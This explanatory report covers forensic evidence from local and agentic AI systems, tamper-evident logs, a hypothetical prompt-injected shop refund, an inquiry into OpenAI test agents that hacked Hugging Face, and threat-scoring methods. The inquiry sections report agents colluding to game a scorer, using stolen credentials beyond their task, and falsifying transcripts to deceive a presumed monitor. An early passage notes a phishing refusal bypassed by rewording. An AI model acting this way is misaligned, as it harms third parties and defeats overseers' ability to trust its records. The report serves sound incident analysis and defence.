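How much of a conversation survives depends heavily on the software. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined three programs that run a downloaded model on a person's own computer, where no provider keeps a copy of the conversation. Murtuza ran the same ten prompts in each program on Windows and Linux, then searched the disk after a normal shutdown.

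LM Studio, which has a graphical chat window, saved every prompt and reply with times and settings. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed at the command line but no replies, and it doesn't record prompts that other software sends through the API. The third program, llama.cpp, left no prompts on disk when the user typed them in its interactive mode, but prompts included in the command that started the program survived because the operating system keeps a history of commands.

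LM Studio's chat files contain what the user typed, which can differ from the formatted text that the model received. LM Studio can display the formatted text live, but saves it only if the user asks it to. Requests from other programs go into a separate store, so an examiner who read only the chat files would miss any automated use.

Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of program may indicate technical skill and awareness of forensic methods. This is weak evidence, because people also choose llama.cpp for its speed and modest hardware requirements.

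Software that relies on a provider's servers can also leave traces on the user's computer. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) acted as a suspect on one Windows 11 machine. ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email from an invented bank, but wrote an email with the same details when they asked for a regular one. They then found text from that email in the computer's working memory, both before and after they deleted the application, as long as nobody had restarted the machine.

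Traces of the ChatGPT application in the Windows registry, a database of settings, survived both deletion and a restart. They are good evidence that someone installed the application, but much weaker evidence of what that person wrote. Network recordings identified which computers were communicating, but only if the researchers were recording at the time. The researchers also obtained prompts and user details through the account's export function, which an investigator can use only with access to the account.

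Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues did not test encrypted disks. Their memory captures were 16 GB each, but they describe the computer as having 64 GB and don't explain the difference. The captures may therefore have missed some of what was in memory.

Agents leave records of actions as well as conversations. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine, accepts requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, edit files and send emails. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, copied the disk of a machine running OpenClaw before and after each of a series of actions, then compared the copies to see which files each action had changed.

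| Question | Found on the disk | Missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | Full messages with times and, for Telegram, the sender's name and account number | Nothing reported for the channels tested |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool request, with an identifier that links it to its result | Detailed activity logs older than 24 hours |
| Which model and settings did it use? | The model's name, changes of model during a session, and earlier copies of the settings | The full tool descriptions sent to the model |
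| What information did the model have? | Memory files, and changes the agent made to them | The assembled input, and changes that people made directly |
| Why did it act? | The reasoning text that the provider returned | The full reasoning of models whose providers return only summaries |

Deleting a session in OpenClaw leaves the transcript on disk, renamed and removed from the index, so an examiner can still read it. But OpenClaw deletes activity logs older than 24 hours when it starts up, so an owner who restarts the agent to see whether it still misbehaves may destroy evidence. Losing these logs also makes tampering harder to detect, because a tool request that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript.

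Some records are easy to misread. When the main agent gives a task to a helper agent, the instruction appears in the helper's transcript as a user's message. An examiner who took that label literally would attribute the agent's decision to a person. Reasoning text also needs careful reading. Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that models often leave out the cues that influenced their answers.

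Repeating an action didn't always produce the same records. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. A missing scheduled task is therefore poor evidence that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and other records that ordinary code creates were the same in every run.

Gruber and Hilgert did not examine working memory or network traffic, which might have held some of the missing input. Search scope may also partly explain why Walker and colleagues recovered no structured record of tool use in an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building groups of agents. According to Gruber and Hilgert, Walker and colleagues had not treated reasoning or tool records as categories of evidence, and AutoGen's developers had phased out its runtime logging.

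### Showing that a record is unaltered

Once an examiner has a transcript, the other side in a dispute may claim that someone edited it. A single hash protects a finished file, but a log keeps growing. Log software can deal with this by including the previous record's hash in each new one:

hash of record *n* = Hash(hash of record *n* − 1, contents of record *n*)

If someone at the shop alters record 500 in a log of 1,000, the hash of that record and every later hash will change. Anyone who kept a copy of the old final hash can detect the alteration. If nobody outside the shop has a copy, the shop can recalculate the last 501 hashes and produce an altered log that passes every check. Murtuza recommends chained hashes for programs that run models locally, but the hashes offer little protection against the log's owner unless someone else holds the final one.

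Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, propose a system for chatbot conversations in which the user and the server both sign the result:

1. Each question and its answer form one record, together with the model's name and settings, details of any uploaded files, the time and the previous record's hash.
2. If the user edits a question or asks for a new answer, the chain splits into branches and the system keeps both versions.
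3. The system combines the final hashes of a conversation's branches in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This hash is called a Merkle root.
4. The system combines the roots of all the user's conversations in the same way.
5. The user's device and the server check the final root, and each signs it with its own private key.

Once both parties have signed a conversation, neither can alter it without the other's key. Combining hashes in pairs to form a tree also protects privacy. If the shop built one tree from a day's 20,000 conversations, it could prove that a particular conversation was among them by disclosing that conversation and about 15 hashes, without revealing what any other customer wrote.

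When a conversation is deleted, VCT replaces its root with a hash of the old root and the time of deletion. An examiner can then tell that the conversation existed and check any surviving copy against the old root.

In a prototype with about 21 KB of content per exchange, the security data added 0.9% to storage. With very short messages, it took up about three times as much space as the text, because hashes and signatures have a fixed size. Most updates took about 9 milliseconds with the longer content, but the tests excluded network delays and the model's response time.

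The signatures would prove different things at the shop depending on who signs. A VCT record has no separate fields for a system prompt, retrieved passages or tool requests. If the customer and the shop signed their conversation, the record would prove what the customer wrote and what the assistant replied, but not what was on the returns page. If the shop and the provider signed each exchange at the endpoint, the "question" would be the whole assembled input, including any planted sentence. The second arrangement would be much more useful for finding a cause, although Xing and colleagues designed VCT for people chatting with a model.

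Neither arrangement shows that a record was true when the system created it. If the lookup tool returned the wrong delivery date, the record would contain that date and still receive two valid signatures. An agent that writes its own log could also enter something false before anyone calculates a hash. Xing and colleagues state that VCT doesn't check whether answers are correct, and that their security analysis doesn't cover malicious collusion.

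The record may also be incomplete. VCT stores a question only after the server returns a valid answer, so an attack that made the request fail would leave no entry. An examiner who counted the signed records would underestimate the number of attempts.

The signed model name partly meets the requirements for version attestation. It prevents the provider from later denying which model it claimed to have used, but it does not prove that the provider used that model.

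### Four explanations for one refund

Suppose that the shop's log contains the complete input, every tool request and result, and any version code that the provider returned. There are four plausible explanations for the refund of 3 March:

- Injected page: a supplier's page contained an instruction to approve refunds.
- Changed model: the provider had introduced a version that handled the returns policy differently.
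- Tool fault: the lookup tool gave the delivery date as 3 February, which made the refund look valid.
- Ordinary error: the model read the correct policy and date but treated the returns period as 60 days.

With four explanations, there are six pairs to separate:

| Pair | Artefact that separates them | What remains in mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Injected page or changed model | The complete input, which shows whether the model received an instruction | The history of edits to the page |
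| Injected page or ordinary error | The retrieved passages within that input | The page's history, but no record of whether the application retrieved it |
| Injected page or tool fault | The lookup result, which contains either the right date or the wrong one | The correct date in the order database |
| Changed model or tool fault | The same lookup result | The correct date, and the history of the tool's code |
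| Tool fault or ordinary error | The same lookup result | The correct date, and the history of the tool's code |
| Changed model or ordinary error | Version codes from before and after the change, and reruns of the input on both versions | The shop's weekly samples of the endpoint's replies |

The complete input and the lookup result separate five of the six pairs, but the shop deletes both records on 2 April. The remaining pair is hard to separate even with the full log, because the old version also made mistakes. The shop would need to know whether the new version makes this mistake more often, and it can't learn that from a single refund. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, only the provider can still compare the two.

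Finding a planted instruction in the input wouldn't settle the matter by itself, because the model might have requested the refund anyway. The shop could send the saved input to the endpoint 20 times as it was and 20 times without the instruction, with the saved lookup result in place and no payments connected. Suppose the model requests a refund in 14 runs with the instruction and in one run without it:

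share of such refunds expected anyway = 5% ÷ 70% ≈ 7%

By this estimate, about one refund in 14 would have gone out without the instruction. The estimate is rough because one request in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%, and at that rate the share would be one in three. It also assumes that the instruction never makes a refund less likely and that the endpoint still serves the model used on 3 March.

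Several causes can combine. For example, a planted sentence might have sat harmlessly on the page for weeks until a new version of the model began to follow it. All four explanations also require that the order check ignored the returns period. The shop can confirm that weakness from its code and fix it without knowing which of the four is correct.

In mid-April, the shop can still see the page as it was on 3 March. If the page contained an instruction, the shop can combine it with the old system prompt and an invented customer message, then test whether the assistant requests a refund. If it does, the shop knows that the instruction could have caused a refund, but not that it caused this one. If the page contained no instruction, the customer could still have typed one into the chat.

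The customer may have a screenshot, but it would show only the visible conversation, and screenshots are easy to forge. If the provider also deletes requests after 30 days, nobody has a copy of the complete input.

If the page was clean, the shop can tell the bank that the refund broke its returns policy and that the order check didn't compare dates. It can't say whether the lookup tool, a change to the model, the customer's wording or an ordinary mistake led to the request. For future cases, it could keep the complete input and tool results of every conversation that ends in a refund. At 200 refunds a day and 30 KB per record, a year of records would take up about 2.2 GB. They would contain customers' personal details, so the shop would have to restrict access to them and set a date for deleting them.

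## The independent inquiry into the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

OpenAI gave the people who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face far more text than they could read, whereas the shop cannot explain one refund because its log has expired.

Hugging Face hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked it, and they were not serving customers. The test, ExploitGym, was a set of exercises in which an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. It had turned off some of the safeguards its products have so it could measure the models' full ability.

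ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. On 8 July, agents with impossible tasks began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages they could all reach. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. On 10 July an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved.

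These models carried out the attack in a test with reduced safeguards, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents deployed to customers would behave this way. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The outside investigators thought OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was not part of their task.

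### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They describe the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

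| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Questions | Which models took part; their instructions; the sequence of actions; the agents' reasoning; concealment; collaboration; whether the test itself contributed |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
| Time on site | Two days at first, six in the end |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
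| Payment | None, but OpenAI gave free API credits, of which the investigators used about $400,000 |
| Excluded | Earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The official period was longer, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so Fortune's dates are a fair description of the evidence.

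OpenAI used its right to redact. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also removed some numbers, including details of how many agents it had launched. The investigators kept the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and they wrote that it had not. Readers have to trust that judgement, but they are better off than if the report hadn't mentioned its redactions.

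The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning, which outsiders seldom see, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. This was sensible containment, but it kept the investigators from querying the model, so they could not rerun saved inputs with and without a suspected trigger.

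### Whether the records were complete

The inquiry relied on two kinds of record. One was a copy of the agents' main message board. Its roughly 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning and often millions of tokens long. The inquiry's account changed as more transcripts were added.

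| Visit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later 285; a partial copy of the board, with the full copy arriving on the last day | No confident conclusions, because the investigators were unsure how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts | Evidence that these transcripts contained only a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, for a total of about 1,300 | A nearly complete set, in which the investigators discovered falsified entries |

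OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in. That method could miss an agent that organised others without interacting with Hugging Face itself. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler and more neutral rule, searching the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address. The larger set also allowed the investigators to correct a basic misreading of "PHASEONE", a word that recurs on the board. They had taken it for a stage in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given other agents hundreds of assignments.

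To measure how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators identified the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and identified six. Because the sample was so small, six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 20% to 64%. OpenAI then repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them to their writers. This confirmed that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the investigators back to see a larger set.

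With the larger set, an AI system working for the investigators traced 93 of 100 new messages to the exact action that had produced them. It linked six more to a likely agent and could not place one. The report's breakdown adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because some had gaps or ended early.

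A sample of 100 supports these figures only roughly. For 99 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 94.6% to 99.8%, so "well over 95%" is likely but slightly too strong to establish from this sample. For 93 out of 100, the interval runs from 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on restarts that had erased parts of transcripts, put the lost activity at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with the sample.

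The sample is much weaker evidence about rare events. A kind of message that appeared nowhere among the 100 could still make up 3% of the board, or nearly 1,900 of its roughly 63,000 messages. The missing passages may also include a disproportionate share of risky behaviour, because some agents crashed while experimenting on their own machines. Tracing messages from the main board can't measure communication elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages in the package store. The investigators thought that plausible but did not check it carefully, and they also found some agents sharing files through outside services.

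### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained entries that misreported what the agent had done. In their reasoning, many agents had concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it, although OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

Investigators normally treat a log as an unbiased record. In this case, the agents under investigation had written false entries into the log, so the investigators had to consider whether they could still trust the rest. Every falsification they found was a small, obvious experiment. They searched for subtler or more extensive cases and found none. They also argue that tampering that leaves no trace is so far beyond a crude experiment that they would have expected to see attempts in between.

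This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search that missed some cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that started the message board. The 7% is therefore a minimum. The investigators also accept that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

The investigators consider it unlikely that the message board was significantly altered, but they do not rule it out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages before 14 July and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. They also had to accept OpenAI's word that it had not edited the transcripts, because OpenAI, the company under investigation, was first in the chain of custody.

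Confidence in the records therefore depends on agreement between sources that no single party controlled. If a message appears on the board, in its writer's transcript and in the transcript of an agent that replied, a false entry in one of them is unlikely to explain the match. In a post of 6 October, METR concluded that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

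### AI analysts and their mistakes

The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators also read many messages and selected passages themselves.

The investigators admit to several errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart it prepared, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The first search for deception missed the falsified entries. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% in one search and around 50% in earlier ones with looser criteria. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent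 at all* (2026), Greenblatt describes the analysts' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description. The first analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the write-up, suggested that it might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk calls the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

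A second opinion from the same model is a weak check, since both copies are likely to miss the same things. A model from another company might have made different mistakes. The investigators could also have hidden known examples of tampering among the transcripts to see how many the analysts found. They noticed no case of an analyst lying to them, but they doubt they would have detected one.

The investigators could not have done the work in six days without this help. The errors matter most where an analyst reported that no agent had done something, and least where it quoted a passage, because a person can look the passage up.

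### Which findings are strongest

The sequence of events has the best support. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators worked them out from moments when an agent had seen the current time. When they hid known times and estimated them by this method, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. Hugging Face's records also agree with OpenAI's on important points. For example, OpenAI says the credentials it found among the agents' files included two that Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, so nobody can tell how far the attack would otherwise have gone.

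The figures for scale are approximate but fairly reliable. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and an AI search of the transcripts indicated that about 700 of them joined the attack. The participation rate depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests, and if the total was 20,000, only 3.5% of them joined the attack. The higher rate is more useful for understanding what happens once agents find a way to communicate.

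Evidence about motive is weaker. "Motive" here means a reason that an agent wrote down, and models often leave out what influenced them. An AI analyst labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several labels allowed per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

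Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's earlier account, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they were trying to steal solutions to the test. Of 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in the solutions, so most must have had both motives, and the data only weakly support ranking one above the other. The evidence is much clearer that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task, since several wrote this explicitly and carried on. The searches found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

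The investigators could say least about where the behaviour came from, because their terms excluded its origin in training. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that training had overlapped with a period when agents were already using an earlier message board. In the first note on that board, dated 12 May, an agent asked others to upload a file it needed for its task.

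This explanation is plausible, but the investigators did not examine the evidence for it, which OpenAI controls. A proper test would train similar models with and without the suspected influences and compare them. The agents' own reasoning strongly supports the finding that impossible tasks encouraged cheating, but even that finding lacks a comparison run in which every task had a solution.

### The dispute over independence

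The Indian Express objects that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the inquiry to one week and let the researchers in for only a few days. In a letter of 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for the inquiry.

The objection about scope is strongest when applied to OpenAI's own conduct. By its own account, the company received an alert on 27 June and traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity made the store unavailable, and OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI published these events, but under the inquiry's narrow terms the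 outside investigators could not assess whether the staff should have acted differently.

The investigators can partly answer objections to the inquiry's scope, because six of their seven questions closely resemble ones that METR had proposed for such inquiries before it agreed the terms. OpenAI added only the question about the test itself. On independence, the investigators acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

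That admission deserves credit, but it also confirms part of the criticism, because readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher. Still, the report includes plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and the company itself reran the test that showed its first dataset was inadequate. The larger problem is that the inquiry depended so much on OpenAI's goodwill. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the data it had already supplied because assembling more would take too long. If it had not changed its mind nine days later, the published report would have lacked the falsified entries and most of the agents' activity.

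OpenAI presents the inquiry as one part of its response. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend) had failed as much as security had. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its report drew on the outside investigators' work, and CrowdStrike, the security company that validated key findings, was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so the report is not a second independent account.

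METR wants later inquiries to go further. According to The Decoder, it has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how the behaviour arose from training. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them. METR has also called for outside researchers to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as employees who study similar questions. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September.

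On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones criticises the arrangement because OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo's team speaks to and must approve what Transluce sees. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

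Apollo's terms improve on the July terms in some respects. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training data and model versions saved during training. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

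## From findings to a risk estimate

An investigation can establish what happened without showing how much to spend on preventing a repeat. The shop has a threat model, some test results and one refund it can't fully explain. Its owner wants to know which problem to fix first, which requires a ranking, and whether it is worth £200 a month to have staff review suppliers' edits, which requires an estimate in pounds.

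### Two people score one threat

DREAD is a quick way to rank threats. Raters score each threat on five factors, usually from 0 to 10, and average the scores. Tete (2024), in *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, uses STRIDE to identify threats and DREAD to rank them.

Suppose a developer and a customer service manager at the shop both rate the threat that a supplier's page contains instructions for the assistant to approve refunds.

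| Factor | Developer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 3: the cap limits each payment to £100 | 7: payments continue until someone notices |
| Reproducibility (how reliably the attack works) | 4: the model ignores most planted instructions | 9: the page stays up, so the attacker can keep trying |
| Exploitability (how easy the attack is) | 3: the attacker needs a supplier's account | 8: a supplier has one already and only has to type a sentence |
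| Affected users | 1: only the shop loses money | 6: the page reaches everyone who asks about returns |
| Discoverability (how easily an attacker finds the weakness) | 4: outsiders can't see the retrieval store | 10: prompt injection is common knowledge |
| Average | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The raters have different scenarios in mind, so neither has made a mistake. The developer pictures a single attempt by an outsider, and the manager pictures a dishonest supplier with weeks to spare. If they agreed on the scenario before scoring, their marks would probably move closer together. Recording only the mean of 5.5 would hide their disagreement.

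Averaging also treats the factors as interchangeable. A threat that scores 1 for damage and 9 on every other factor averages 7.4, while one that could ruin the business, with 10 for damage and 4 on every other factor, averages 5.2. None of the factors covers how many people are likely to attempt the attack.

### CVSS and the privileges an attacker needs

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) leaves raters less freedom by giving them a few fixed values for each factor. According to *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026), it is the de facto standard for software vulnerabilities, and public databases score only its base metrics. These describe features of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and across user environments.

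In version 3.1, the base metrics cover how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to do something, whether the effects spread beyond the component attacked, and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each value stands for a number, and part of the formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

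*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, uses "token wasting" to show how much a threat's score depends on the assumptions behind it. In this attack, a thief uses a victim's access key to run up charges. The review says the score rose when the privileges required changed from high to none, but in its tables the score falls from 6.9 to 4.8, and the earlier score already assumes that the attacker needs no privileges.

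For a threat whose effects spread, as here, the score is 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to one decimal place. With impact at 4.7, changing only the privileges required from none to high lowers exploitability from 1.6 to 1.0 and the score from 6.9 to 6.2. Both scores are in the medium band (4.0 to 6.9).

Another of the review's examples is consistent. The threat of someone impersonating a user scores 6.4 for a cloud application and 5.0 for a chatbot on the user's own device, where the attacker would need physical access or malware.

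The shop's planted instruction has a CVSS score of 4.3 if the attacker needs an ordinary supplier account and the attack is simple, works over the network and does limited damage to integrity. It would score 5.3 if the attacker needed no account and 2.7 if only an administrator could edit the page. Raising the refund cap from £100 to £500 would leave the score at 4.3 if the raters still considered the damage limited. CVSS has optional metrics for adapting a score to a particular business, but the adapted score still doesn't estimate how often an attack will happen or what it will cost.

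### Whether the scores separate attacks

A score helps rank threats only if it differs between threats that deserve different priorities. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested this in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, using 56 published attacks on language models, eight in each of seven classes. They scored each attack with DREAD, CVSS, OWASP's Risk Rating and SSVC, a decision tree for deciding how urgently to respond.

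Mansour Bahar and Wazan then measured how much each factor varied. Attack vector had the value "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. In SSVC, 53 attacks had the same value for exploitation, because somebody had published a demonstration of each. DREAD damage scores were mostly 7, 8 or 9, and within a class, the standard deviation of most DREAD factors was around 10% of the mean. They conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for such attacks.

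The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Factors that barely vary can still combine into very different totals, and the CVSS scores of the eight attacks that poison a model or plant a backdoor ranged from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical). Some of the similarity may also come from the way the attacks were rated. Three language models supplied the marks, and the researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged the marks, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. More fundamentally, similar scores would be correct if the attacks were similarly dangerous, and the study has no independent measure of danger.

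When tested on nine known software vulnerabilities, the three models reproduced every official CVSS value for seven of them, but every SSVC value for only one. The official scores are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

In Moia and colleagues' scoring, most jailbreak threats also received the same few values, because a successful jailbreak has much the same consequences however the attacker achieves it. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding an attack's success rate to the score, including its cumulative success over repeated attempts. This would help if the rates came from comparable tests.

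### Scores made for language models

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) keeps CVSS but applies it to a whole route through an attack tree. The analyst scores how easy each step is, combines the scores, and adds the impact only at the attacker's final goal. Where several conditions must all hold, the route is as easy as its hardest step. If no catalogued vulnerability matches a step, the analyst uses the values of a similar one and records why.

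This fits the shop's tree better than scoring "prompt injection" by itself, but the hardest-step rule doesn't account for the number of steps. If the planted instruction depends on four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, all four hold about 6% of the time. The rule would give this route the same exploitability as one that needs only one of those conditions.

Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*, built a new metric on the scanner Garak. It gives a chatbot separate scores for risk to its operator, to its users and to other people. In simplified form, each is:

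score = 10 × failure rate × weight for difficulty × multiplier for context

The result can't exceed 10. The weight is 1.1 if the chatbot misbehaves unprompted, 0.77 if a simple request is enough and 0.44 if the user needs an advanced technique such as prompt injection. The context is the industry or the users' age. For age, the multiplier ranges from 0.5 for users aged 18 to 29 to 1.5 for those under 18 or over 65.

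The researchers tested the metric on a chatbot that answers questions about a university's rules, using three language models that are now old. Requests to write scam messages succeeded 62% to 99% of the time. Yet the scores for risk to other people were 2.5 to 3.0 out of 10, which counts as low on the metric's scale.

The multipliers explain the gap. One model wrote the scam in 99% of simple requests, which comes to 7.6 after weighting for difficulty. Its published score was 3.0, so the context multiplier must have cut the score by more than half. That makes little sense for a scam, whose victim need not have any connection with the university. The difficulty weights have a similar flaw, because some are lower partly because a user who provokes the failure shares the blame, which doesn't reduce the victim's loss.

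The industry ratings are based on the cost of data breaches and the number of AI policies in each sector. This method rates manufacturing as medium sensitivity, and finance and education as low. The metric also leaves out excessive agency, so the shop's refund tool would not affect its score. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues did not compare the metric's scores with harm in real deployments. The shop could use the metric to see whether the same chatbot improves between two scans, but has no reason to believe that a score of 3 means low risk.

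### How a risk matrix reverses a ranking

Many organisations put their ratings into a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, where each cell has a label such as "low" or "high". OWASP's Risk Rating works this way. When Moia and colleagues used it, they noticed that a threat with a lower product of likelihood and impact could get a higher label. One threat scored 5.8 for both likelihood and impact, a product of 33.1, and was labelled "medium". Another scored 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact, a product of 24.4, and was labelled "high" because its likelihood was above 6, where "high" begins.

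Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that such errors are a general property of matrices. The idea behind the proof is simple if the size of a risk is its frequency multiplied by its severity:

1. Take two neighbouring cells with different labels, separated by a line at severity *s*. Both cover frequencies from *f*₁ up to a higher value, *f*₂.
2. Choose one risk just on the higher-rated side of the line, with a frequency close to *f*₁. Its size is about *s* × *f*₁.
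3. Choose another just on the lower-rated side, with a frequency close to *f*₂. Its size is about *s* × *f*₂.
4. The risk with the lower label is therefore the larger one.

Rating problems by whether they are frequent or severe can rank them in the wrong order wherever the thresholds are set. Suppose a shop calls a problem frequent if it happens more than ten times a month and severe if it costs more than £50 each time. A problem with neither feature is low risk, and one with either is medium. Eleven errors a month at £5 each would then rate as medium and cost £55, while nine at £45 each would rate as low and cost £405.

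Matrices also put very different risks in the same cell. One £1 error a month is "low", and so are ten £50 errors a month. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

The errors are worst when frequent problems tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random ranking can then do better than the matrix. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, both dividing lines are at 0.5, and every risk lies on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity. The risks in the "low" cell then have sizes between 0.125 and 0.141, while those in the "medium" cells are all smaller than 0.125. The matrix gets every comparison between a "low" and a "medium" risk wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. The shop's risks may well follow this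 pattern, since wrong answers about returns are common but cost the shop little, and large false refunds are rare.

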